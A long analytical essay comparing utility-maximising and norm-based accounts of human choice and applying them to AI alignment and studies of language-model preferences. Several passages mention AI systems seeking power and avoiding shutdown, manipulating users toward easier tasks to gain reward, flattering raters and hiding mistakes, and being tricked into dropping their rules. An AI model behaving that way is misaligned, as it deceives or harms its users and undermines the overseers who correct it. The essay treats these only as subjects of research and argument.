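To test whether conscience is the motive, we can imagine a woman who has promised to visit a sick friend and could take a pill to forget the promise. If she only wants to avoid guilt, the pill is as good as the visit and takes less time. If she refuses the pill, she must want something else, such as to keep her word. Opp could count keeping her word as an outcome, but then he and Elster would disagree about little more than the meaning of "outcome". To keep such explanations from becoming circular, Opp requires researchers to measure a motive separately from the behaviour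 it is meant to explain.

Anderson objects to treating a norm as one preference among others. On her view, people often resolve a conflict rationally by deciding which set of priorities has authority in the situation, much as a judge decides which court should hear a case. In a congressional debate, for example, a member can't argue for a spending bill by saying it will make her rich. Private gain doesn't count as a reason in that debate, so a larger gain wouldn't improve her argument.

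If Anderson is right, the size of the reward should hardly matter where people accept a norm's authority. The die-roll experiments support her, since people lied about equally often whether they could gain a few cents or $50. At the traffic light, however, many more people waited when the punishment was strong, so some people do seem to consider the consequences when deciding whether to follow a rule.

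UniDistance's *Normen als Verpflichtungen*, a summary of a research project on why people obey the law, describes a laboratory experiment that supports a view like Anderson's. Legal norms made people less likely to search for self-serving information, and most people complied whether the norm demanded generosity or selfishness. The researchers conclude that legal norms work as obligations and not as another consideration to weigh. But a high φ could also explain these results, because someone who is certain to obey doesn't need information that might justify disobeying.

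### What it explains to call people maximisers

Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, discusses Herbert Gintis, who defended utility maximisation while arguing that people are often unselfish. Hodgson repeats the familiar point that some utility function will fit any behaviour, but his more important objection is that the theory doesn't identify people's motives. Knowing that parents maximise utility, for example, doesn't help a day-care centre predict whether a small fine will make them more or less punctual.

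Hodgson also argues that the theory covers too much. Experimenters have found that rats, like human shoppers, have downward-sloping demand curves, and one economist has applied the same kind of utility function to everything from bacteria to bears. A theory that fits all of them can't explain much about what is specific to humans. Hodgson adds that economists can derive definite predictions from it only by making further assumptions about what people want.

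His argument about altruism is weaker. He says that helping someone can leave a person worse off, even counting the "warm glow" of having helped, and that a utility maximiser would never accept this. He is treating utility as a measure of how well off someone is. If utility only represents her preferences, a sacrifice can have the highest utility even if it makes her miserable.

Gintis and Helbing use the word in this second sense. They concede that their model "expresses but does not explain individual preferences", and they claim only that people act as if they were maximising, like a billiards player whose shots we can predict with equations that the player never solves. In their model, a person's preferences can include honesty, loyalty and conforming to norms, and can depend on the social situation. They argue that this lets sociologists study roles and norms with the same mathematics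 that economists use for markets.

Gintis and Helbing also point out that the theory makes substantive assumptions. For example, it assumes that people don't engage in wishful thinking, so the probability someone gives to an event doesn't depend on how much she stands to gain from it. They accept that this assumption is sometimes false, as when a person buys a lottery ticket for the pleasure of believing she might win.

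Hodgson and Gintis therefore agree that psychology has to explain where preferences come from, and Hodgson accepts that utility functions can be useful shortcuts. These functions are most useful when evidence from one situation limits what we can say about another, as a φ measured at the traffic light does and a taste invented to explain one choice does not.

### Expected-value reasoning as a learned custom

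Economists usually take preferences as given and derive behaviour from them. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people act by completing patterns learned from their culture. They model the mind on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue.

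In their theory, a person notices a situation, which brings relevant memories to mind. She may then ask herself questions, and each answer adds to what she has in mind. Finally, she predicts what someone like her would do next, and does it. The prediction gives each possible action a probability, so she may not always act the same way. She remembers what happened, and patterns that come up often enough gradually become automatic.

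Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so she will probably eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she should be even less likely to eat the apple, and the rule should affect her whenever she comes across apples. If the banana were replaced with a plate, she wouldn't need to remember anything to avoid eating the plate, because she has long known that people don't eat plates. If she asks herself when her next meal is and remembers a feast in an hour, she may eat nothing.

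We could describe all of this with utilities, by deciding how much Alice likes apples and how much she minds disappointing Bob. Leibo and colleagues think we don't need these numbers. They adapt March and Olsen's two sets of questions and treat both as procedures that people learn:

| Rationality | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| What are my options? | What kind of situation is this? |
| What would follow from each? | What kind of person am I? |
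| Which has the highest expected value? | What does a person like me do in a situation like this? |

People also learn when to use each procedure, and in some roles comparing expected values is the appropriate thing to do. A manager works out costs and benefits partly because colleagues would criticise a decision made without this analysis, and an economist whose paper violates the axioms of expected utility can expect a journal to reject it.

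Other skilled people may seem to be solving such problems when they are not. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2021 study of bow makers among the Hadza of Tanzania, who get most of their meat by hunting with bows. The experts didn't know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". This is good evidence that they didn't work out the whole design for themselves. But a bow maker who copies the traditional method may still have results in mind, like the cook who soaks her cassava.

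Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, but argue that pattern completion can explain the same effects, because a manager whose aim is to raise profits will think of what managers with that aim usually do. Economists have to assume both that people maximise and what they want in each situation, whereas pattern completion needs only one mechanism, which also explains how people acquire their tastes and why these change. Leibo and colleagues conclude that if the two theories explain the same facts, we should prefer theirs because it is simpler.

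### Testing the pattern-completion theory

The theory can fit any choice if we decide afterwards what the person had in mind. We can say Alice remembered Bob's request if she eats the banana, or forgot it if she eats the apple. To test the theory, we would have to specify her memories and cultural knowledge before she chooses.

The theory then predicts that if we replaced everything a person remembers others doing in a situation with a different action, she would become more likely to do the new one. It also predicts that a norm that has become automatic will survive distraction and will change through repetition, not reflection. Leibo and colleagues say that sound arguments are no more likely to change such a norm than unsound ones. An experimenter could test this by giving people either a sound or an unsound argument for standing further apart when they talk, then measuring the distance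 a month later. If only the sound argument had an effect, this part of the theory would be wrong.

Unfamiliar incentives are a harder test of Leibo and colleagues' theory. Suppose a machine pays people 9 cents a minute for keeping a hand on a blue square and 12 cents for a green one, then swaps the rates without warning. No custom covers this, but most people would presumably move their hands. Leibo and colleagues can say that people are applying a procedure for comparing expected values that they learned elsewhere. That may be true, but anyone who follows this procedure is comparing results, so the theory would explain how people learned to do this without showing that they do anything else.

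People may not need to learn from their culture to respond to rewards. The rats in Hodgson's example respond to prices without any human customs to copy. Leibo and colleagues start with adults who already have a culture, and acknowledge that their approach explains less about how people develop before acquiring one. If other animals respond to rewards, we would expect people to have some capacity to do so before they learn any norms.

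New York taxi drivers also responded more to pay as they gained experience. If repetition alone formed habits, drivers who often went home early on good days should have become more set in that routine. The theory could explain the change if drivers copied successful colleagues or remembered which shifts had gone well, but then their earnings would help determine which pattern they followed.

The argument from simplicity depends on what we count. Pattern completion is one mechanism, but it needs a whole culture's worth of knowledge, a person's memories and the questions she asks herself. The traffic-light model needs two payoffs, two scores and a φ for each person. That is much simpler for one task, but an economist might need a different utility function for every new situation, whereas a trained predictor could be reused. If the predictor worked in a thousand situations without adjustment,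 it might be the simpler theory. Leibo and colleagues make a theoretical case and don't compare their predictions with data on human choices, so they have not yet shown that the two theories explain the same facts.

### Comparing models on the same data

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) compares models of people's beliefs about norms. Participants considered scenarios, including one about littering, and judged how likely a norm was to exist after someone broke it or failed to enforce it. The model that best fitted their judgements assumed that norms affect both what people want and what they do, while models with only one of these effects fitted less well. This is evidence about how people explain one another's behaviour, and their explanations could be wrong.

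*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) applies a utility function with a selfish part and a norm part to large Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. The norm part gains weight when a player follows the norm or sees others follow it, and loses weight when she or others break it. In this model, players always respond to others' cooperation, whereas some earlier researchers thought people did so only if they had just cooperated themselves. A weight that changes with experience can fit more patterns than a fixed one, so a good fit is weaker evidence unless the model also predicts new data.

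Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, compared four models with 5,950 demands and replies from ultimatum-game experiments. They programmed simulated players of three kinds:

- Money learners care only about their own earnings and tend to repeat choices that have paid well.
- Value players maximise a utility function that gives weight to both wealth and fairness.
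- Norm players do what they think others expect. A responder accepts demands up to the average of those she has seen, and a proposer aims halfway between the lowest demand that responders have rejected and the highest they have accepted.

The fourth model was a mixed group of value players and norm players. With 1,000 units to divide, the other three models compared with people's first-round choices as follows:

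| | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 129 | 81% |
| Money learners | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Value players | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Norm players | 494 | 178 | 50% |

The value players came closest to people's results, but they never change their behaviour, whereas people's demands rose slightly over ten rounds. Norm players matched people's demands in the later rounds but not their acceptances. Mixed groups did best overall. When about 10 of the 32 players followed norms, most of the results were close to people's. However, the mixed groups did not reproduce a rise in acceptances after the fifth round.

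The value players are maximisers, so these results support adding fairness to a utility function more than they support either side of the wider dispute. The value players' close match to people in the first round is also unsurprising, because Mercuur and colleagues tried about 80,000 combinations of two settings and kept the one that came nearest to people's average demand and acceptance rate.

The norm players' acceptance rate is low largely because their rule is to reject every demand above the average, which is about half of them. Someone who followed a norm of accepting any demand up to 60% could accept far more demands. A fairer comparison would try several norms, fit each model to one group of people, and test its predictions on another.

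## Humans as the model for artificial agents

Anyone who builds an AI system to help people needs a theory of what people want, and a mistake in the theory can do harm because the system will act on it. Most designers have assumed that people roughly maximise utility. Researchers also use humans to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. If capable people don't maximise expected utility, advanced AI systems may not either.

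### Learning what people want from noisy choices

A common method in machine learning is to watch what people choose and work out which utilities would explain it. Since people aren't perfectly consistent, researchers usually assume that they are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of choosing an option c is

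P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of c).

The "rationality parameter" β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as it rises, she comes closer to always choosing the best one.

Suppose someone gets a utility of 2 from tea and 1 from coffee. If β is 1, she chooses tea with probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73. If β is 3, the probability is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³) = 0.95. An observer who sees her choose tea 73 times in 100 can infer only that β times the difference in utility is about 1. She may like tea a little more and choose carefully, or like it much more and choose carelessly.

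The formula can also mistake obedience for enjoyment. Suppose that one person does the traffic-light task many times and, although waiting costs her money, waits on seven occasions in ten. If the observer's model includes only time and money, it gives

β × (utility of waiting − utility of going early) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

This is positive, so the observer concludes that she prefers to finish later with less money. An assistant that acted on this conclusion would waste her time and money even when she had no rule to follow.

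Adding a term for the rule would solve this problem only if the observer already knew that the rule existed and why she obeyed it. If she waits because she expects others to wait, she may stop waiting when they do, but she won't if she waits out of respect for the rule.

The formula fits other human habits poorly too. It implies that adding an option to a menu never changes the relative chances of choosing the others, so it can't describe a diner who orders steak only when frogs' legs are also on the menu. It also treats mistakes as random. If an employee stays out of a pension plan every year because she keeps putting off the paperwork, an observer using the formula becomes more confident each year that she doesn't want a pension.

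### Why behaviour can't reveal both goals and biases

An obvious remedy is to infer people's biases along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough for this. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The employee's behaviour fits all of these descriptions:

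| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A pension | She puts off paperwork |
| More money to spend now | She chooses well |
| Nothing | She would do the same things whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She chooses perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does at each moment | She always picks the worst option |

Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof assumes that the observer can already predict everything she does.

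When several theories fit the facts, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person's goals and planner. The last three descriptions in the table are simple by this measure, since a program that contains a record of her behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of them. A realistic description has to specify the size of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, so simplicity favours the absurd descriptions. Nor can simplicity be used to distinguish a realistic description from its opposite, in which both the person's goals and her way of pursuing them are reversed, because the reversal takes only a few lines.

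The proof that the absurd descriptions are among the simplest assumes a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue but don't prove that realistic descriptions are longer.

People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often reach the same judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible choice. They call these "normative assumptions" and think an AI system would need some too.

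It is not obvious which assumptions to give such a system. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment on the Allais problem, people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A system that records someone choosing A and D must be designed to treat the choice as either a bias to correct or a preference to respect. Asking the person may not settle which it is, since the experiments in Ohio and Bonn suggest that people's answers depend partly on how they are asked.

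Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. On this assumption, habit can be a reasonable way to avoid the effort of planning, and a system should give more weight to choices that people have thought about for longer. This is more plausible than assuming that people make mistakes at random, but the choices people think about longest aren't always a better guide to what they want. In the study of electricity plans, people who calculated more seemed to leave out some of what they cared about.

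### Aligning systems with a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and revise them as they learn, reflect or adapt to their circumstances. Sometimes they have no preference. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she would probably be poor and a rich country with no political freedom may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. An assistant that gave each country a utility could push her towards one before she had made up her mind.

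Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role. In their view, a general-purpose assistant should meet the standard of a good human assistant, who doesn't presume to know what people want and helps them think through hard choices without making those choices for them. A good assistant also lets people's values change without manipulating them, and may refuse requests to harm others.

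They argue that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers, and developers train the system to produce the kind that people rate highly. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they want it for themselves. A rater with no interest in tax law, for example, can still recognise a clear explanation of it. Researchers nevertheless often describe this method as learning people's preferences.

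This approach avoids mistaking every choice for a desire, but raters can be biased too. If they tend to favour long answers, their ratings alone won't show whether longer answers are more helpful or the raters are biased towards length. Someone also has to decide what the role requires, and a widely accepted standard can still be terrible, as blood feuds show. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, and suggest giving more weight to those most at risk of harm, because a majority of raters may not notice an insult to a minority.

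Standards can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods rely on judgements that date from when developers collected them. A system trained on opinion in Tinghsien in 1889, when foot-binding was still nearly universal there, would have kept recommending the practice after everyone had abandoned it.

### Appropriate behaviour for chatbots and robots

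Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, also want AI systems to behave as their situation requires. They argue that societies work because people who disagree have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, including shared ideas of what is appropriate. They object to the idea that society has a hidden common goal for AI systems to discover and pursue. Trying to align AI with one set of values may impose one group's values on another.

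They compare a chatbot to the moderator of an online forum, except that the chatbot has to moderate its own writing. The right standard depends on the setting. A system that helps write a fantasy game may describe violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten, and a comedy writer's assistant can make jokes that a customer-service agent shouldn't.

Leibo and colleagues think that language models have made it much easier to specify an artificial agent's task, including its exceptions. In 2016, researchers worried about how to design a cleaning robot that would throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray phones, because they assumed that a designer would have to write a reward function covering every such exception. A language model can already recognise that a phone probably belongs to someone, and its user can just tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues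 say that such systems are more likely to fail by dropping their assigned role, as when a user tricks a chatbot into ignoring its rules.

However, people can know a norm without following it, as the Ik showed. If a developer also trained the cleaning robot by rewarding it for clearing floors quickly, it might learn to throw phones away even though it could say that they belonged to someone. So the old worry can return when developers reward a system for results.

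Leibo and colleagues propose decentralising the later stages of training and making AI systems sensitive to norms and to sanctions, which they define as expressions of social approval or disapproval. This would let different communities teach a system different standards, though some communities could teach it bad ones.

### Whether inconsistent agents lose out

The argument that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility starts with money pumps, which are sequences of trades that make an agent with circular preferences lose money. Similar arguments support the other axioms of expected utility theory. A capable agent should learn to avoid such losses. If it comes to satisfy all the axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that it will act as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

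This prediction matters for safety. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite results showing that, for a wide range of utility functions, such an agent would seek power over its surroundings and try to avoid being shut down. More resources usually help an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are, and it can't achieve them after it is shut down.

Humans are the obvious counterexample to the claim that capable agents must maximise expected utility. People have built cities and computers, yet none of the 168 students in *Ever since Allais* fitted expected utility exactly. American households' food purchases were often inconsistent, but a trader could have extracted only a little money from most of them, and would have had to notice the inconsistencies first. There may therefore not be much pressure to get rid of such inconsistencies.

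People who expect AI systems to be more consistent can point out that taxi drivers responded better to pay as they gained experience, and that professional traders violated expected utility less often than students. Training may also select for consistency more strongly than evolution and culture did. A developer can run a program millions of times and adjust it after each loss, while a person gets one life and may never notice a small mistake. Small differences can also compound. If two trading programs start with equal funds, and one grows them by 1% a round and the other by 0.9%, the first will have about 2.7 times as much after 1,000 rounds.

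But training can correct only the mistakes it measures. A program that loses money by trading shares until it holds the ones it started with will score badly, whereas an assistant that ranks joke A above B, B above C, and C above A may not be penalised. Training could therefore produce systems that are very consistent at their main task and inconsistent elsewhere.

### What the coherence arguments prove

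Even a perfectly consistent agent may be hard to predict. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo both point out that we can describe many kinds of behaviour as maximising utility, including the behaviour of an agent that does nothing. The same problem arises when we assign a utility of 1 to whatever a person does. To predict that a system will seek power, we also need to know something about what its utility function covers.

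Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Elliott Thornley disputes the argument for completeness. Suppose an agent has a ticket for a week in Rome. It has no preference between the ticket and a piano, so it agrees to swap. It also has no preference between the piano and the same ticket with a £50 fee, so it swaps again. It now has the ticket it started with and is £50 poorer.

Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. It gave up the free ticket, so it should refuse the one with a fee. An agent that follows this rule can have incomplete preferences, which no utility function represents, without taking a sure loss. The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and once it has the piano, it behaves much as if it preferred the piano to the ticket with the fee. Still, the agent doesn't need a complete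 ranking from the start to avoid sure losses.

For many utility functions, finding choices that satisfy the axioms would also take an impractical amount of computing, so even a very capable agent would have to approximate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an argument by Adam Bales that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer to build systems that are consistent only within a task, like tools. Changing the reward function with each task may not achieve this. Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 10 for an easy request and 4 for a hard one, and maximises its total reward. It gains 6 by persuading a user to replace a hard request with an easy one. They propose giving the assistant no preference between sequences of tasks, so that it tries to do each task well but has no reason to influence which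 one comes next. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to do this at scale.

These objections weaken the claim that every advanced agent must maximise expected utility, but they don't show that AI systems will be safe. A developer could deliberately build a maximiser, and an agent with some inconsistent preferences could still pursue a harmful goal effectively.

### Whether human restraint depends on approval

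People who pursue their goals skilfully usually stop short of fraud or violence, possibly because they want others to think well of them. Asch's subjects gave far fewer wrong answers when the group couldn't hear them, and people who reported die rolls seemed to care about looking honest. If human restraint depends on a drive for approval, we can infer little from it about whether a capable AI system without that drive would be restrained.

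A person who wants to deserve respect has a reason to admit a mistake that nobody has noticed, but a system that only maximises its ratings does not. Training with human ratings doesn't necessarily instil that desire. A system that produces answers people approve of may have learned to be helpful, or it may have learned to flatter and hide its mistakes.

Social approval can't explain all human restraint. About a fifth of people in the traffic-light experiments said they would follow the rule no matter how few others disapproved of breaking it. Language models also learn from a great deal of writing by people who keep rules, so they may reproduce this behaviour without the feelings behind it. A good test would be whether a system keeps to a rule when it would gain by breaking it and has strong evidence that nobody will find out.

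### Whether language models have consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They used 500 outcomes and presented each pair in both orders. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled groups of three outcomes produced a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would have produced cycles in a quarter of the groups.

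Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. The low rate of cycles in the models' preferences is good evidence of transitivity, but only for fixed outcomes. Maximising expected utility also requires consistent choices between lotteries.

A later test found similar consistency in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility ranking to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and used it to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94% of the time on average. But as the title suggests, a stated preference doesn't always work as an incentive.

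The strongest criticism concerns the choices that a single ranking doesn't explain, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as random noise around fixed average utilities. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption in seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. If a model has one ranking with random noise and usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of the other choices. All seven models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. In one set of dilemmas, a driverless car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

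Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. Suppose it ranks three options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce a cycle, as can also happen when a committee votes.

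On the moral dilemmas, the best-fitting explanation gave Gemma 4 31B a single ranking and DeepSeek-R1 14B the equivalent of nearly five, compared with 2.6 for human answers. But OLMo 3 7B also had nearly five rankings of American cities by population, which have only one correct order, so some of the rankings may reflect muddled knowledge rather than different values. Multiple rankings also can't explain every inconsistency, because several models broke the rule on tasks where they seemed to have only one ranking.

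These findings can be reconciled. Most pairs of outcomes are far apart in a ranking, so one ranking can predict most choices even if the model's choices among closely ranked outcomes form cycles. *Utility Engineering* also reported its low rate of cycles for the largest models, while Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small ones.

Asking for amounts of money is a stricter test. Someone with a single utility function for money and goods who would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock should be willing to pay about $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared language models' answers to questions like these and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. But the models were estimating a person's preferences, so the result doesn't show that the models' own preferences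 are inconsistent.

### Similar choices for different reasons

The way a choice is described can also sway language models. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on choices between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Before some of the questions, the researchers added a detail that tends to make people think about either pleasure or practicality. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a detail suggesting pleasure.

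Some of these details, such as whether the buyer wanted a treat, might reasonably affect a choice. Others, such as the payment method, are harder to justify. The models chose the premium version 36% more often when the buyer paid with a gift card or credit instead of from a bank account, even though the buyer could keep any unspent money in both cases.

The models' choices resembled people's, but the process behind them seemed different. Sun and colleagues were testing the theory that thinking about pleasure makes people pay more attention to quality and less to price. They could measure this in ten models, and only 26% of the combinations of model and detail showed both changes. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably less sensitive to context. Matching human choices is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave like a person in a new situation.

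Results from other tests are mixed on whether models become more rational as they improve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, maximised expected gains by default, with little loss aversion and without the distorted probabilities that prospect theory describes. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as how probable something is. Telling models to be rational also reduced their biases, so a test result may depend on the instructions as well as the model.

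### Whether models expect people to be rational

A system that infers what people want also needs to know how people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models to predict people's answers to 9,831 problems from the choices13k collection. When the models reasoned before answering, their predictions were often closer to the option with the highest expected value than to what people chose:

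| Model | Correlation with highest expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with the option that had the highest expected value. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were closer to people's choices.

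When GPT-4o predicted choices without reasoning first, the correlation between its predictions and expected value fell to 0.28, but their correlation with people's actual choices also fell, to 0.48. Expected value is a narrow standard of rationality, because someone who dislikes risk can maximise expected utility while turning down the gamble with the highest average payoff. The models erred by predicting that people would choose almost entirely by average payoff.

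These models date from 2024. The 2026 results on thinking models concern their own choices and don't show whether newer models predict people better.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, in which a model sees what someone chose and infers what they like. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices. People tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though they often don't themselves. If an assistant mistakes someone's bad habit for a genuine wish, a person checking its work may therefore make the same mistake.
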